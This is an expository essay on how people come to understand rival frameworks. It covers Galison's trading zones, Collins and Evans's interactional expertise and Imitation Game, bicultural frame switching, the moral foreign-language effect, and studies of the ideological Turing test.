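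Cooper finds a better reply in what MacIntyre said about Aquinas. MacIntyre thought that statements are untranslatable only at a particular stage in a language's history, and that a sufficiently gifted speaker of both languages can extend one of them until it can express what it previously could not. This brings him much closer to Davidson, who never denied that people can learn new concepts. It also means that not everyone who judges a rival tradition has to be fluent in its language. The first people to judge it have to learn that language from within, but if they then extend their own language, later speakers can use it to assess the rival's claims.

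## Trading zones and interactional expertise: communicating with partial fluency

Learning a rival tradition's language as fully as MacIntyre required takes years. Most people never learn any framework but their own that well, yet they trade and work with people who see the world differently. The historian of physics Peter Galison has studied how groups do this with a simplified common language. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied outsiders who learn to talk like specialists without learning to do the specialists' work.

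### Trade without agreement

Modern physicists include theorists, experimenters and builders of instruments. Each group has its own conferences and journals, and the groups often disagree about which entities exist and what would prove it. Kuhn had used such differences to tell one scientific community from another. Galison recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* that this left him stuck, because by Kuhn's criteria theorists and experimenters working at the same time were incommensurable, but they plainly managed to talk.

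Galison's answer, in *Image and Logic* (1997), was the trading zone, a setting where groups agree on how to exchange things while disagreeing about what those things mean. *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from that book, gives an example from the Cauca Valley in Colombia. Some peasants there hide a peso note in their hand while a priest baptises a child, and believe that the note receives the baptism instead. When they spend it, they quietly call it by name and expect it to return with other notes from the recipient's pocket. The landowner who sells them eggs thinks of money as neutral. They can still trade because they only need to agree on the price.

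Galison took his terms for the languages of trading zones from linguistics. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin is a simplified language, made from parts of at least two others, that nobody speaks as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. For example, the Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea used a simplified form of their own language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule, the colonial police, many of whom did not speak Motu, adopted and expanded this version. Released prisoners, often men of high standing, then took "Police Motu" home to their villages.

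### Radar at MIT

Late in 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up its Radiation Laboratory to develop radar, using a British device that produced microwaves. Physicists and electrical engineers worked at adjacent desks in room 4-133. The engineers knew how to design radio circuits, but their methods did not work for microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component. Energy would radiate away from such a component, so the laboratory sent microwaves through hollow metal pipes and cavities instead. The physicists could describe the fields inside a pipe with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but an engineer could not solve those equations for every junction in a radar set.

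The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger and his co-workers began by deriving practical rules from Maxwell's equations. As the war went on, Schwinger adopted an old engineering method, the equivalent circuit. To work out how a loudspeaker will affect the rest of a system, an engineer can replace it on paper with a few ordinary electrical components that give the same output for the same input. Schwinger treated the junctions of pipes the same way. The physicists worked out the fields and expressed the results as values for imaginary components, which the engineers could then handle with their usual algebra. Galison suspects that the physicists supplied something like the vocabulary of this pidgin, and the engineers its syntax, the rules for combining elements.

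The engineers and physicists only had to agree on what would come out of a component for a given input, which either group could measure. They could do this without the engineers following the field theory or the physicists believing that a hollow pipe contained coils and capacitors.

Physicists can even share a symbol without agreeing on what it stands for. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a textbook in two volumes, the first for experimenters and the second for theorists. ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first volume and for a field of operators that create and destroy particles in the second. Readers of one volume can still agree with readers of the other on how to calculate the way a photon bounces off an electron.

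The radar pidgin later became a creole, as the laboratory's seminars turned into university courses and students could learn microwave electronics without first training in field theory or traditional radio engineering. Working on radar also changed how Schwinger did physics. In quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, physicists could not calculate what happens at arbitrarily high energies. Schwinger put the unknown details into a few parameters, as he had done with the insides of a junction, and calculated only what experimenters could measure. He later credited his radar work for this approach, known as renormalization, which the physicist Paul Dirac resisted until his death.

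In *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* (2018), Lenfle and Söderlund use the Radiation Laboratory to argue that such projects practically force people to create a common language. Wartime pressure certainly helped there, but trade can also start without it. Around 1990, string theorists and geometers tried to count the curves of degree three on a geometrical space. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. Neither group understood the other's methods, and at first the disputed number was all they had in common. Then the mathematicians found an error in their computer program and arrived at the physicists' figure. Within a few years the two groups were writing papers together.

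### Was Kuhn wrong?

Kuhn wrote in 1962 that Newton's mass and Einstein's can be measured in the same way only at low speeds, and that they are different concepts even then. Galison points out that early twentieth-century physicists compared rival theories of mass at very high speeds. Kaufmann and Bucherer deflected fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and worked out from the deflection how hard the electrons were to push sideways. Max Abraham thought an electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. H. A. Lorentz agreed about the source of the mass but thought the sphere flattened as it moved. Einstein started instead from how people measure space and time with rulers and clocks.

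All three accepted that the experiments were relevant to their theories, which made different predictions. At four-fifths of the speed of light, for example, Abraham's theory makes an electron about 1.47 times as hard to push sideways as at rest, while Lorentz's and Einstein's both make it about 1.67 times as hard. When Kaufmann's results seemed to favour Abraham, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but accepted that it was relevant.

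So Kuhn overstated the difficulty of comparing theories, but his later claim that some statements have no exact translation still holds. Lorentz and Einstein disagreed deeply about what mass was, but they predicted the same deflection, so these experiments could not settle their disagreement. Galison himself says laboratories are about coordinating action and belief, "not about translation". His creoles also resemble the hybrid specialties, such as physical chemistry, that Kuhn described in 1990. The example of the radar engineers and physicists shows that the kind of mixed language Kuhn mentioned may take only a few years to develop.

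But a working pidgin is poor evidence that its speakers understand each other. The landowner in the Cauca Valley could sell eggs for decades without learning that his customers gave names to some of their money.

### Talking physics without doing it

Collins and Evans are interested in people who understand much more than a pidgin requires. They call fluency in a specialist community's language, without the ability to do its work, interactional expertise, and they call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. The idea of interactional expertise owes much to Collins's years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars produce. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls first interviewing them in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and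 talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner, though he could not do a calculation or help build a detector.

An argument from 2000, which Collins and Evans (2015) reprint in *Expertise Revisited I*, shows how much Collins could do. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Some scientists wanted more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype first. Barish told Collins that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement that the large detectors would need. It had not, so Collins suggested that power recycling might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but thought such noise would be merely technical. Collins could not have got his question from a phrasebook,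 so he was doing what MacIntyre called going on and going further.

Collins and Evans explain this by separating language from practice. A community needs people who play tennis before it can have a language of tennis, but they think one member could learn that language without ever holding a racket. Their strong interactional hypothesis is that, in a test of language alone, such a person could in principle do as well as a player. Their first evidence was Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a woman who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently, though they admit the account is not a reliable source for this purpose. Critics reply that people with more practical experience tend to understand a field better. Collins and Evans answer that such people have usually also heard more of the field's talk, so the effects of practice and talk are hard to separate.

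### The Imitation Game

To test the idea, they adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, a member of the group and an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which.

Their first players were colour-blind. Judges with normal colour vision questioned a colour-blind person pretending to see colours normally, alongside someone who did. In the reverse game, colour-blind judges questioned a person with normal vision pretending to be colour-blind. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that judges could not tell people who were well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who were not well socialised in it. Colour-blind people do well because they have spent their lives among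 people who talk about red lights and green grass, whereas people with normal vision seldom hear the colour-blind talk about how they tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

Collins and Evans then tested blind people, expecting the hypothesis to fail for them, but blind people also passed as sighted much better than sighted people passed as blind. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, note that the judges in this study had written their own questions, some probably harder than others, and that some people had played several roles. Arsal and colleagues gave everyone the same task, describing their thoughts as they crossed a street, and showed judges one transcript at a time. They too found evidence that people acquire interactional expertise by immersion.

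Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. This is impressive but limited evidence. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and editing removed obvious signs of style from the answers. The panel was also small. Even if one such physicist in four could have identified him, all nine would have failed to about one time in thirteen.

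In 2015 he took a harder version, in which four gravitational-wave physicists marked anonymous answers to eight questions out of a total of 32:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 |

Two other social scientists marked the same answers and gave every group between 17 and 20. People who don't know a field cannot tell who is fluent in it, which is a good reason for the ideological Turing test to use judges who hold the view being imitated.

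By then Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and his expertise had begun to fade. He thought the physicists were all wrong on one question, until he found that he had missed a change in their understanding over the previous decade. Losing touch with the people in the field bothered him more. In two days of emails about the first detection of gravitational waves, he knew only 20 of the 45 writers even roughly, so he often couldn't tell how seriously to take them. Insiders rely on such knowledge all the time. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a respectable-looking paper that claimed to support his earlier detections. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. Someone who knew the field only from its publications might have taken the paper for an important result.

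Galison thinks interactional expertise is a kind of pidgin, a simplified way of talking that leaves out the mathematics. The ban on mathematical questions supports this view. But physicists also talk this way among themselves over lunch, and the argument with Barish was not simple. It seems fairer to say that Collins was fluent in one of the ways physicists talk.

### Passing as a Christian

Later games were much larger. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, asked non-religious people in seven European countries to pass as Christians, and repeated the games about a year later. They scored the pretenders with a pass rate:

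pass rate = 1 − (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know)

A judge's low-confidence identifications count as "don't know". If judges are right 50 times, wrong 20 times and unsure 30 times, the pass rate is 1 − (50 − 20)/100, or 70%.

The researchers expected more pretenders to pass in Italy and Poland, where at least three-quarters of survey respondents had said religion was important in their lives, than in the other five countries, where at most 45% had. Despite some anomalies, the results fit this expectation, and the researchers concluded that they had replicated the results. It is less clear that the pretenders had learned from talk alone, since a non-religious Pole who went to Mass as a child, for example, has practised the religion as well as heard about it. Collins and Evans have also used the game to study relations between men and women and between gay and straight people,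 where an outsider is less likely to be a former member.

### What each kind of fluency costs

A full bilingual can work in both frameworks, an interactional expert can talk in both but work in only one, and a pidgin speaker can neither talk nor work in the other group's framework.

| | Cost | What it allows | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bilingualism | Years of study or shared life, and care to keep two vocabularies apart | Solving problems in either framework and judging whether one explains the other's failures | May lead to conversion or drift, but need not |
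| Interactional expertise | Years of talk with practitioners, and regular contact afterwards | Following technical arguments, joining in and making reasonable judgements | Often sympathy, less clearly agreement |
| Pidgin | Joint work on a particular task | Agreeing on actions and results | Little effect on core beliefs, though it may change methods |

A pidgin is enough for people who only need to settle what to do. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had irreconcilable values. Early meetings went badly, but the groups eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without giving up their values. Galison does not know why this approach works in some disputes and not in others.

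There is less evidence on how interactional expertise affects belief. Collins came to like the physicists and their project, though he still argued with their director. The non-religious people who passed as Christians in these games show that someone can talk like a believer without believing. But the games cannot show how often such fluency leads to conversion, because anyone it had converted would have taken part as a Christian.

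## Bicultural people and switching between two frames

Bicultural people, who have absorbed two cultures by living with both, can interpret events in either culture's way without pretending, unlike the non-religious people who passed as Christians in the Imitation Game. A reminder of either culture can change how they explain the same event, an effect that psychologists call frame switching. This suggests that one mind can hold two interpretive systems and alternate between them. But the experiments mostly concern what people notice and emphasise, and provide much less evidence about what they believe to be true.

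### Why is one fish ahead of the others?

In 1994 the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng showed students in China and the United States cartoons of a blue fish swimming near a group of fish. American students tended to explain the blue fish's movements by something about the fish itself, such as its leading the others. Chinese students tended to explain them by something about the group, such as its chasing the blue fish. The two nationalities did not differ when the cartoons showed a circle and a rectangle, so the difference seemed specific to social events.

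Ying-yi Hong, Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez used a version of this task in 2000 to test people who knew both cultures. Their 75 participants were students in Hong Kong, a mostly Chinese city that Britain had ruled until 1997. Some saw Chinese icons such as the Monkey King, some saw American icons such as Superman and the US Capitol, and others saw neutral pictures. The students then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of the others. Those who had seen Chinese icons gave more weight to causes outside the fish than those who had seen American icons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the effect size f as 0.37 in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*. This measure compares the spread of the groups' averages with the spread within the groups, and psychologists conventionally call 0.25 medium and 0.40 large.

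The proposed explanation is that bicultural people keep both ways of interpreting events in memory, and a cue makes one of them easier to retrieve. Similarly, someone who has just been talking about a river is likely to take "bank" to mean the riverside. The ideas that come to mind must also apply to the event being explained. Ideas about leaders and groups apply to fish that seem to follow one another, but not to a moving rectangle. Under this theory, people with only one culture can also change how they explain things. Americans can think about social pressure if something draws their attention to it, but a picture of a Chinese dragon should not do this unless they have absorbed some Chinese culture.

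No student saw both sets of icons, so the experimenters compared different people and did not observe anyone switching back and forth. Because the students were randomly assigned, the experimenters could reasonably infer that those who saw Superman would, on average, have answered differently after seeing the Monkey King.

### Repeating the experiment

Replication matters here because several famous experiments in which subtle cues seemed to change people's behaviour failed when other laboratories repeated them. Wang and colleagues gave the fish task to 107 students in Hong Kong and 272 in mainland China. They also tested 258 older mainland adults, born before China began opening its economy to foreign companies in 1978, a group earlier researchers had apparently never tested. If the effect depends on knowing both cultures, the pictures should have had little influence on these older adults.

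The table gives each group's average preference for explanations from within the fish, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | After Chinese icons | After neutral pictures | After American icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 2.70 | 3.07 | 3.24 |
| Mainland students | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Older mainland adults | 2.89 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

The gap between Chinese and American icons was 1.48 standard deviations for the Hong Kong students and 1.06 for the mainland students, both very large. For the older adults, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The original finding has therefore been replicated in new samples of students, with somewhat different pictures.

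The size of the effect is less certain. Measured by f, it was 0.18 in a 1997 experiment, 0.37 in 2000 and about 0.62 in the new Hong Kong study. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Older people may also respond less to such cues, whatever they know about America. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study, because those who saw icons had to say which country each one symbolised. The older adults' results do not rule this out, since students may be better at guessing what psychologists want.

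The experiment also required much less than fluency. Only 8.5% of the mainland students had studied abroad, and nobody asked them to judge a difficult new case as an American would. Their scores shifted by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

Some people with two cultures do not switch. Wang and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martin and Shao, in which people who had grown up in multicultural homes or emigrated when young gave the same kinds of explanation after either cue. People who had met their second culture later did switch. Martin and Shao suggested that early mixing produces a single hybrid way of thinking, whereas people who learn two cultures one after the other keep them separate. The Hong Kong students may be a counterexample, because they had known both cultures from childhood and still switched. If Martin and Shao are right, adults who learn a rival framework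 are more likely to keep it separate from their own than to blend the two.

### Cues that work backwards

Some bicultural people respond to a cue from one culture by thinking more like members of the other. In *Negotiating Biculturalism* (2002), Benet-Martínez and colleagues studied Chinese Americans who differed in bicultural identity integration, the degree to which people see their two cultural identities as compatible. Across three studies, those who saw their identities as compatible gave more external explanations after seeing Chinese icons and more internal ones after seeing American icons. Those who saw their identities as opposed did the reverse.

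The second group must have known something of both cultures, since people have to recognise what a cue stands for before they can react against it. This matters to anyone learning a framework they regard as hostile. An atheist who studies theology to refute it may learn the doctrines thoroughly and still find that every sermon brings to mind objections instead of the believer's way of seeing things. If hostility causes this reaction, further study of the doctrines will not stop it.

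But the sense of opposition may not be the cause. The researchers measured how compatible people found their cultures without trying to change it, so another difference between the two groups might explain the result. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mok, who also found that people with conflicting identities sometimes respond against cultural norms and suggested that this may be related to lower openness and higher neuroticism. The direction of the effect can also change with the subject. When the cultural cue was food and the outcome was body image, Asian American women who saw their cultures as compatible moved away from the cue, and those who saw them as opposed moved towards it. The result about opposed identities is therefore less secure than the basic finding about the fish.

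Later work on identity integration distinguished two senses of "compatible". A table in *Bicultural Identity Integration* lists *blendedness*, whether people mix their two cultures or keep them apart, and *harmony*, whether they feel that the two conflict. The distinction is useful for learners of a rival framework. Kuhn warned bilinguals to remember which community they are addressing, which is a reason to keep the two vocabularies apart, but learners can do that without feeling that the two conflict.

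### Do two cultures make people think in more complex ways?

Carmit Tadmor and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2006 that bicultural people learn to reason in more complex ways because they have to answer to two audiences with different expectations. They measured this with integrative complexity, which is how many sides of a question a person recognises and how well the person connects them. Coders rate written answers from 1 to 7. If the question is whether adults should live near their parents, an answer that mentions only family duty would score 1, and one that also recognises the value of independence would score about 3. An answer that explains how the balance between the two changes as parents grow old would score about 5.

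In 2009 Tadmor, Tetlock and Peng reported that bicultural Asian American students, and bicultural Israelis working in the United States, scored higher than people who identified mainly with one of their cultures. The difference appeared when they wrote about work as well as culture. The similar results from two such different groups are encouraging, but they do not show that living with two cultures caused the difference. People who already think this way may find it easier to keep two cultures.

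Benet-Martínez, Lee and Leu found in 2006 that Chinese Americans who saw their two cultures as opposed described them in more complex terms than those who saw them as compatible. Conflict between frameworks might therefore make people both resist a cue and think harder about the differences. But a high complexity score describes the form of someone's reasoning, and a person can weigh many considerations carefully and still reach a false conclusion.

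### Moral choices in a foreign language

People also make different moral choices in a foreign language, though this isn't a case of frame switching. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway train is to push a heavy man in front of it. In the first experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% chose to push him when they read the dilemma in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. In the second, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%. In a milder dilemma, where pulling a switch diverts the train onto a track where it will kill one man, about 80% chose to pull the switch in either language.

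If English and Spanish each brought their own culture's morality to mind, one of the two languages should have made everyone readier to push. The second experiment tested this by including native speakers of both:

| | In Spanish | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Each group was more willing to push when using its foreign language. The increase was 20 percentage points among people who rated themselves more proficient in that language and 32 among the less proficient. It seems to have resulted from the distance that comes with a language people haven't fully mastered.

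Later research confirms the effect but makes it look much smaller. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky choices, with 13,886 participants. Using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or unbiased choice by 1.34. If 20% of people would push the man when asked in their native language, about 25% would when asked in a foreign one. Results varied so much that the researchers expected 95% of similar future studies to find a multiplier between 0.29 and 6.11, where a figure below 1 would mean the opposite effect.

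The moral foreign language effect is most dependable for dilemmas like the footbridge, where the person deciding has to use force on the victim. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, found a difference of 0.32 standard deviations for these personal dilemmas and no reliable difference for impersonal ones like the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the effect as very small even for personal dilemmas. Meta-analyses have produced conflicting results on proficiency. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, but Del Maschio and colleagues, who pooled many kinds of problem, found no influence of proficiency.

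Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed choices only in the footbridge case. The weaker emotions did not account for the different choices. Geipel and colleagues suggested that people have more trouble bringing social and moral norms to mind in a foreign language. If so, beginners in a rival framework have reason to be careful about conclusions that seem compelling in its unfamiliar terms, because their usual objections may not have occurred to them yet.

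### What does the person believe when there is no cue?

The two explanations of the fish are compatible. Morris and Peng also asked people to explain a murder. Americans were more likely to mention the murderer's personality or mental illness, and Chinese people were more likely to mention stress and pressure from society. All of these may have contributed, so someone who thinks first of personality one day and of pressure the next has not contradicted themselves.

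Someone fluent in both the old and new chemistry is in a different position, because the two theories contradict each other about whether lead is an element. If they believed whichever theory the last cue had brought to mind, they would be wrong at least some of the time. To avoid this, they need a belief that stays the same when they switch descriptions, as Kuhn's historian has. The fish experiments do not test for such a belief.

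Many real frameworks combine habits of attention with claims of fact. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing* describes the alternation model, in which people can connect with two cultures without having to choose between them. This is plausible for manners, loyalties and ways of explaining behaviour. A Zande who moved to London could keep both sets of manners, but would still face the question of whether witches exist.

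Emotional responses are harder to classify. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* mentions Greek-English bilinguals who felt concern for the protagonist of a story when they heard it in Greek but indifference when they heard it in English. Neither feeling is a factual claim, but a listener deciding whether to help such a person could not act on both.

When Wang and colleagues used neutral pictures, both groups of students gave answers between the two cued averages, somewhat nearer the American one. This only partly shows what people think without a cue. We can't tell from these averages whether most students held an intermediate view or some leaned each way, and the language of the questionnaire was itself a cue. When the choice between explanations is a matter of emphasis, there may be no further fact about which one a person really prefers.

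Mainland students also agreed more with statements such as "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other" after seeing American pictures than after seeing Chinese ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had found more tolerance of contradiction in East Asia. They suggest that the American pictures reminded students of conflicts between the two cultures in their lives. The questionnaire was not very reliable, and people who say they hold contradictory beliefs may only mean that they feel torn.

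For claims of fact, a bet is a better test. Suppose someone who can talk like a phlogiston chemist had to bet a month's pay on whether anyone can extract phlogiston from lead. If they bet the same way after reading Priestley as after reading a modern textbook, only their way of talking has switched. If their bet changes with the book, they have no settled belief about lead.

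## The ideological Turing test: how it works and what a pass shows

The ideological Turing test (ITT) checks how well someone can speak for a view they don't hold. People who hold the view judge whether they would accept the outsider's statement of it as one of their own. A bet can't measure this, though it may reveal what someone who speaks for two frameworks believes. Ordinary people have done surprisingly well in the versions researchers have run so far, partly because those versions require so little of them.

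### Krugman's remark and Caplan's challenge

The economist Paul Krugman once told an interviewer that liberals can say coherently what conservatives think, because they listen to conservatives, but that conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. He saw a similar divide in economics, where he thought fierce opponents of Keynesian economics could not get a Keynesian argument "remotely right". Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, quoted the remark in a post on Econlib (2011) and proposed a way to test it. Caplan would enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. A voter who was guessing would pick the impostor one time in six, so a perfect impostor would get about 17% of the votes. Caplan offered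 to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

Caplan expected to win because of his education. He had to learn Keynesian economics for his doctorate at Princeton, but a liberal can get a doctorate without learning any libertarian arguments. One reader, an American Jew, thought minorities in general had this advantage and was sure he could pass as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pass as Jews. Another had been a socialist before becoming a libertarian and expected to pass easily as a socialist. A pass by a former believer shows that the person remembers a framework, which is easier than learning one from outside.

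Caplan also thought that such tests could provide evidence about who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, as he thought happens with free trade. But using this argument would require following people from before they learned the position until afterwards, because a single test, like those in the games about Christianity, leaves out the converts.

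The first attempts appeared on Econlib (2011) within days. One reader pointed out that nobody could judge them blind, because they carried their writers' names. The law professor Ilya Somin also tried, and decided that he had not done especially well. He explained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that an imitator has to choose which members of a divided camp to imitate. Some libertarians believe in natural rights, for example, while others support free markets because they make people better off. Whichever kind he imitates, some libertarians can complain that he has misrepresented them.

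### Hawks and doves

The psychologists Robyn Dawes, Singer and Lemons had tried something similar in 1972, during the Vietnam War. They asked student hawks and doves to write statements that the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that the typical dove would. A second group of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant for their own side. Caplan later found the experiment described in a book by Clark McCauley, which he quoted on Econlib (2013).

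Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, and 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, and that hawks hardly exaggerated at all. That seems too strong for the numbers he gives, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least five statements in forty about a quarter of the time. The more informative result is that hawks rejected over a quarter of other hawks' statements. Judging an imitation therefore requires knowing how often the imitated side rejects statements by its own members.

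Dawes and his colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration. People may find signs of moderation in an opponent harder to take in, or they may exaggerate an opponent's position to make its arguments look weaker. Caplan remarked that a well-designed ITT reverses the second motive, since an imitator does better by being accurate. A reader of his post suggested a third explanation, that the doves had accurately described the people *they* called hawks, who may not be the people who call themselves hawks.

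### Veganism, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used three topics that divided Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic. Each writer imagined chatting with someone from each side and gave three reasons each person might offer for their position. This produced 1,200 reasons per topic, half of them imitations of the other side.

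Another 1,200 people rated these reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side read every reason, but only the side being imitated decides whether an imitation passes. For example, if a vegan writes a reason for not being vegan, non-vegans judge it.

Brand and colleagues set two pass marks:

- *Absolute.* An imitation passes with a rater who gives it 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree".
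- *Relative.* The researchers average the ratings that the imitated side gives to its own members' reasons, and round to the nearest whole number. An imitation passes if its rating is at least that high.

Vegans posing as non-vegans passed 32% of the time by the absolute mark and 71% by the relative one. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average, which rounds down to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so an imitation needed only a 4 to pass by the relative mark. Vegans rated their own side's reasons 6.00 on average, so non-vegans posing as vegans needed a 6 by either mark, and they passed 71% of the time. The vegans' imitations averaged 4.46, almost exactly what non-vegans gave the genuine reasons. Their lower pass rate by the absolute mark therefore doesn't show that non-vegans understand vegans far better than vegans understand them.

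| Writers | Posing as | Imitations, average rating | Genuine reasons, average rating | Pass rate, absolute | Pass rate, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Against vaccination | For vaccination | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccination | Against vaccination | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
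| Remainers | Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

(By the stated rule, the two pass rates for supporters of vaccination should be equal, since 5.57 rounds up to 6. The published figures differ slightly.)

The relative mark is fairer, but the vegans' 71% still isn't impressive. Non-vegans rated reasons *for* veganism slightly higher, at 4.55, than reasons against it. Many of them presumably eat meat without a theory about it, which would leave a vegan little framework to learn.

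These rates are also for individual reasons, not writers. If each of a writer's three reasons had an independent 54% chance of passing, all three would pass about one time in six.

Neither side of any topic did reliably better than the other, apart from the non-vegans' misleading lead on the absolute mark. Brand and colleagues had thought that vegans and people who refuse vaccines might do better than their opponents, because minorities constantly hear the majority's view. This is also a common explanation of why colour-blind people do so well in the Imitation Game.

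On the two topics where the researchers asked people about their opponents, those who passed also thought somewhat better of them. The difference on Brexit was small. In the researchers' statistical model, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, the shares who disagreed that their opponents were immoral were 70% and 44% by the absolute mark, but 58% and 56% by the relative mark. The larger gap probably reflects who passed, since most absolute passes on veganism came from non-vegans, who may judge vegans less harshly than vegans judge them.

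The researchers had also predicted that people who read about the topic, or discussed it with those who disagreed, would pass more often, but they found no sign of this. On veganism, people who read and talked about it more did worse by the absolute mark, perhaps again because many of them were vegans, who had the harder task. The number of discussions is also a poor measure of what people heard in them. Someone who quarrels with a brother about Brexit every week may hear the same two slogans each time. Collins, by contrast, spent years talking with physicists to learn how they thought, and they corrected him.

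### Democrats and Republicans

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues Jason Dana and Kris Nichols tested whether readers could tell impostors from real adherents. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes the study, which used data collected in 2019. The researchers asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and offered a bonus to writers who convinced most of their readers. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4.

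The readers might as well have tossed a coin. The researchers measured their performance with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real statements that readers call real, F is the share of fakes that they call real, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A reader who calls 60% of the real statements and 60% of the fakes real scores zero. Readers from both parties scored about zero and called too many statements real. They also thought the fakes sounded as partisan as the real statements, so these writers did not exaggerate the way Dawes's doves may have.

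Strong partisans were as good at imitating the other party as moderates were. Having friends and relatives in the other party, or living in a state that it dominated, made little or no difference. Like the result about discussion in Britain, this counts against the idea that people pick up the other side's view just by being near it. The task may also have been so easy that everyone already knew enough to do it.

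A statistical model that Nichols trained on the statements picked up differences that human readers had missed. It told real from fake about 70% of the time, and a later version did better. Mastroianni also mentions a study with a different result. Mike Yeomans's *The Straw Man Effect* found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. Mastroianni suggests that the issue may explain the difference. Americans constantly hear what the two parties stand for, but they may hear less about why anyone would favour or oppose a particular insurance law.

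These results don't support Krugman's claim that one side understands the other much better, at least among ordinary voters. He was also talking about economists, and none of these researchers gave economists the test.

### What each design can detect

Fluency is made up of three abilities: description, inference and judgement. Most of these tests assess only part of the first.

| | What the imitator does | What the judges decide | What a pass can show |
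|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's chat room | Answers questions for an hour | Which of six people is the impostor | Description, and also inference and judgement if the questions raise new cases |
| Hawks and doves | Writes statements for a typical opponent | Whether they agree | Description of familiar positions |
| Brand and colleagues | Lists three reasons | How strongly they agree | Recall of common reasons |
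| Experimental History | Writes at least 100 words | Whether the writer is genuine | Description, with some ability to connect claims |

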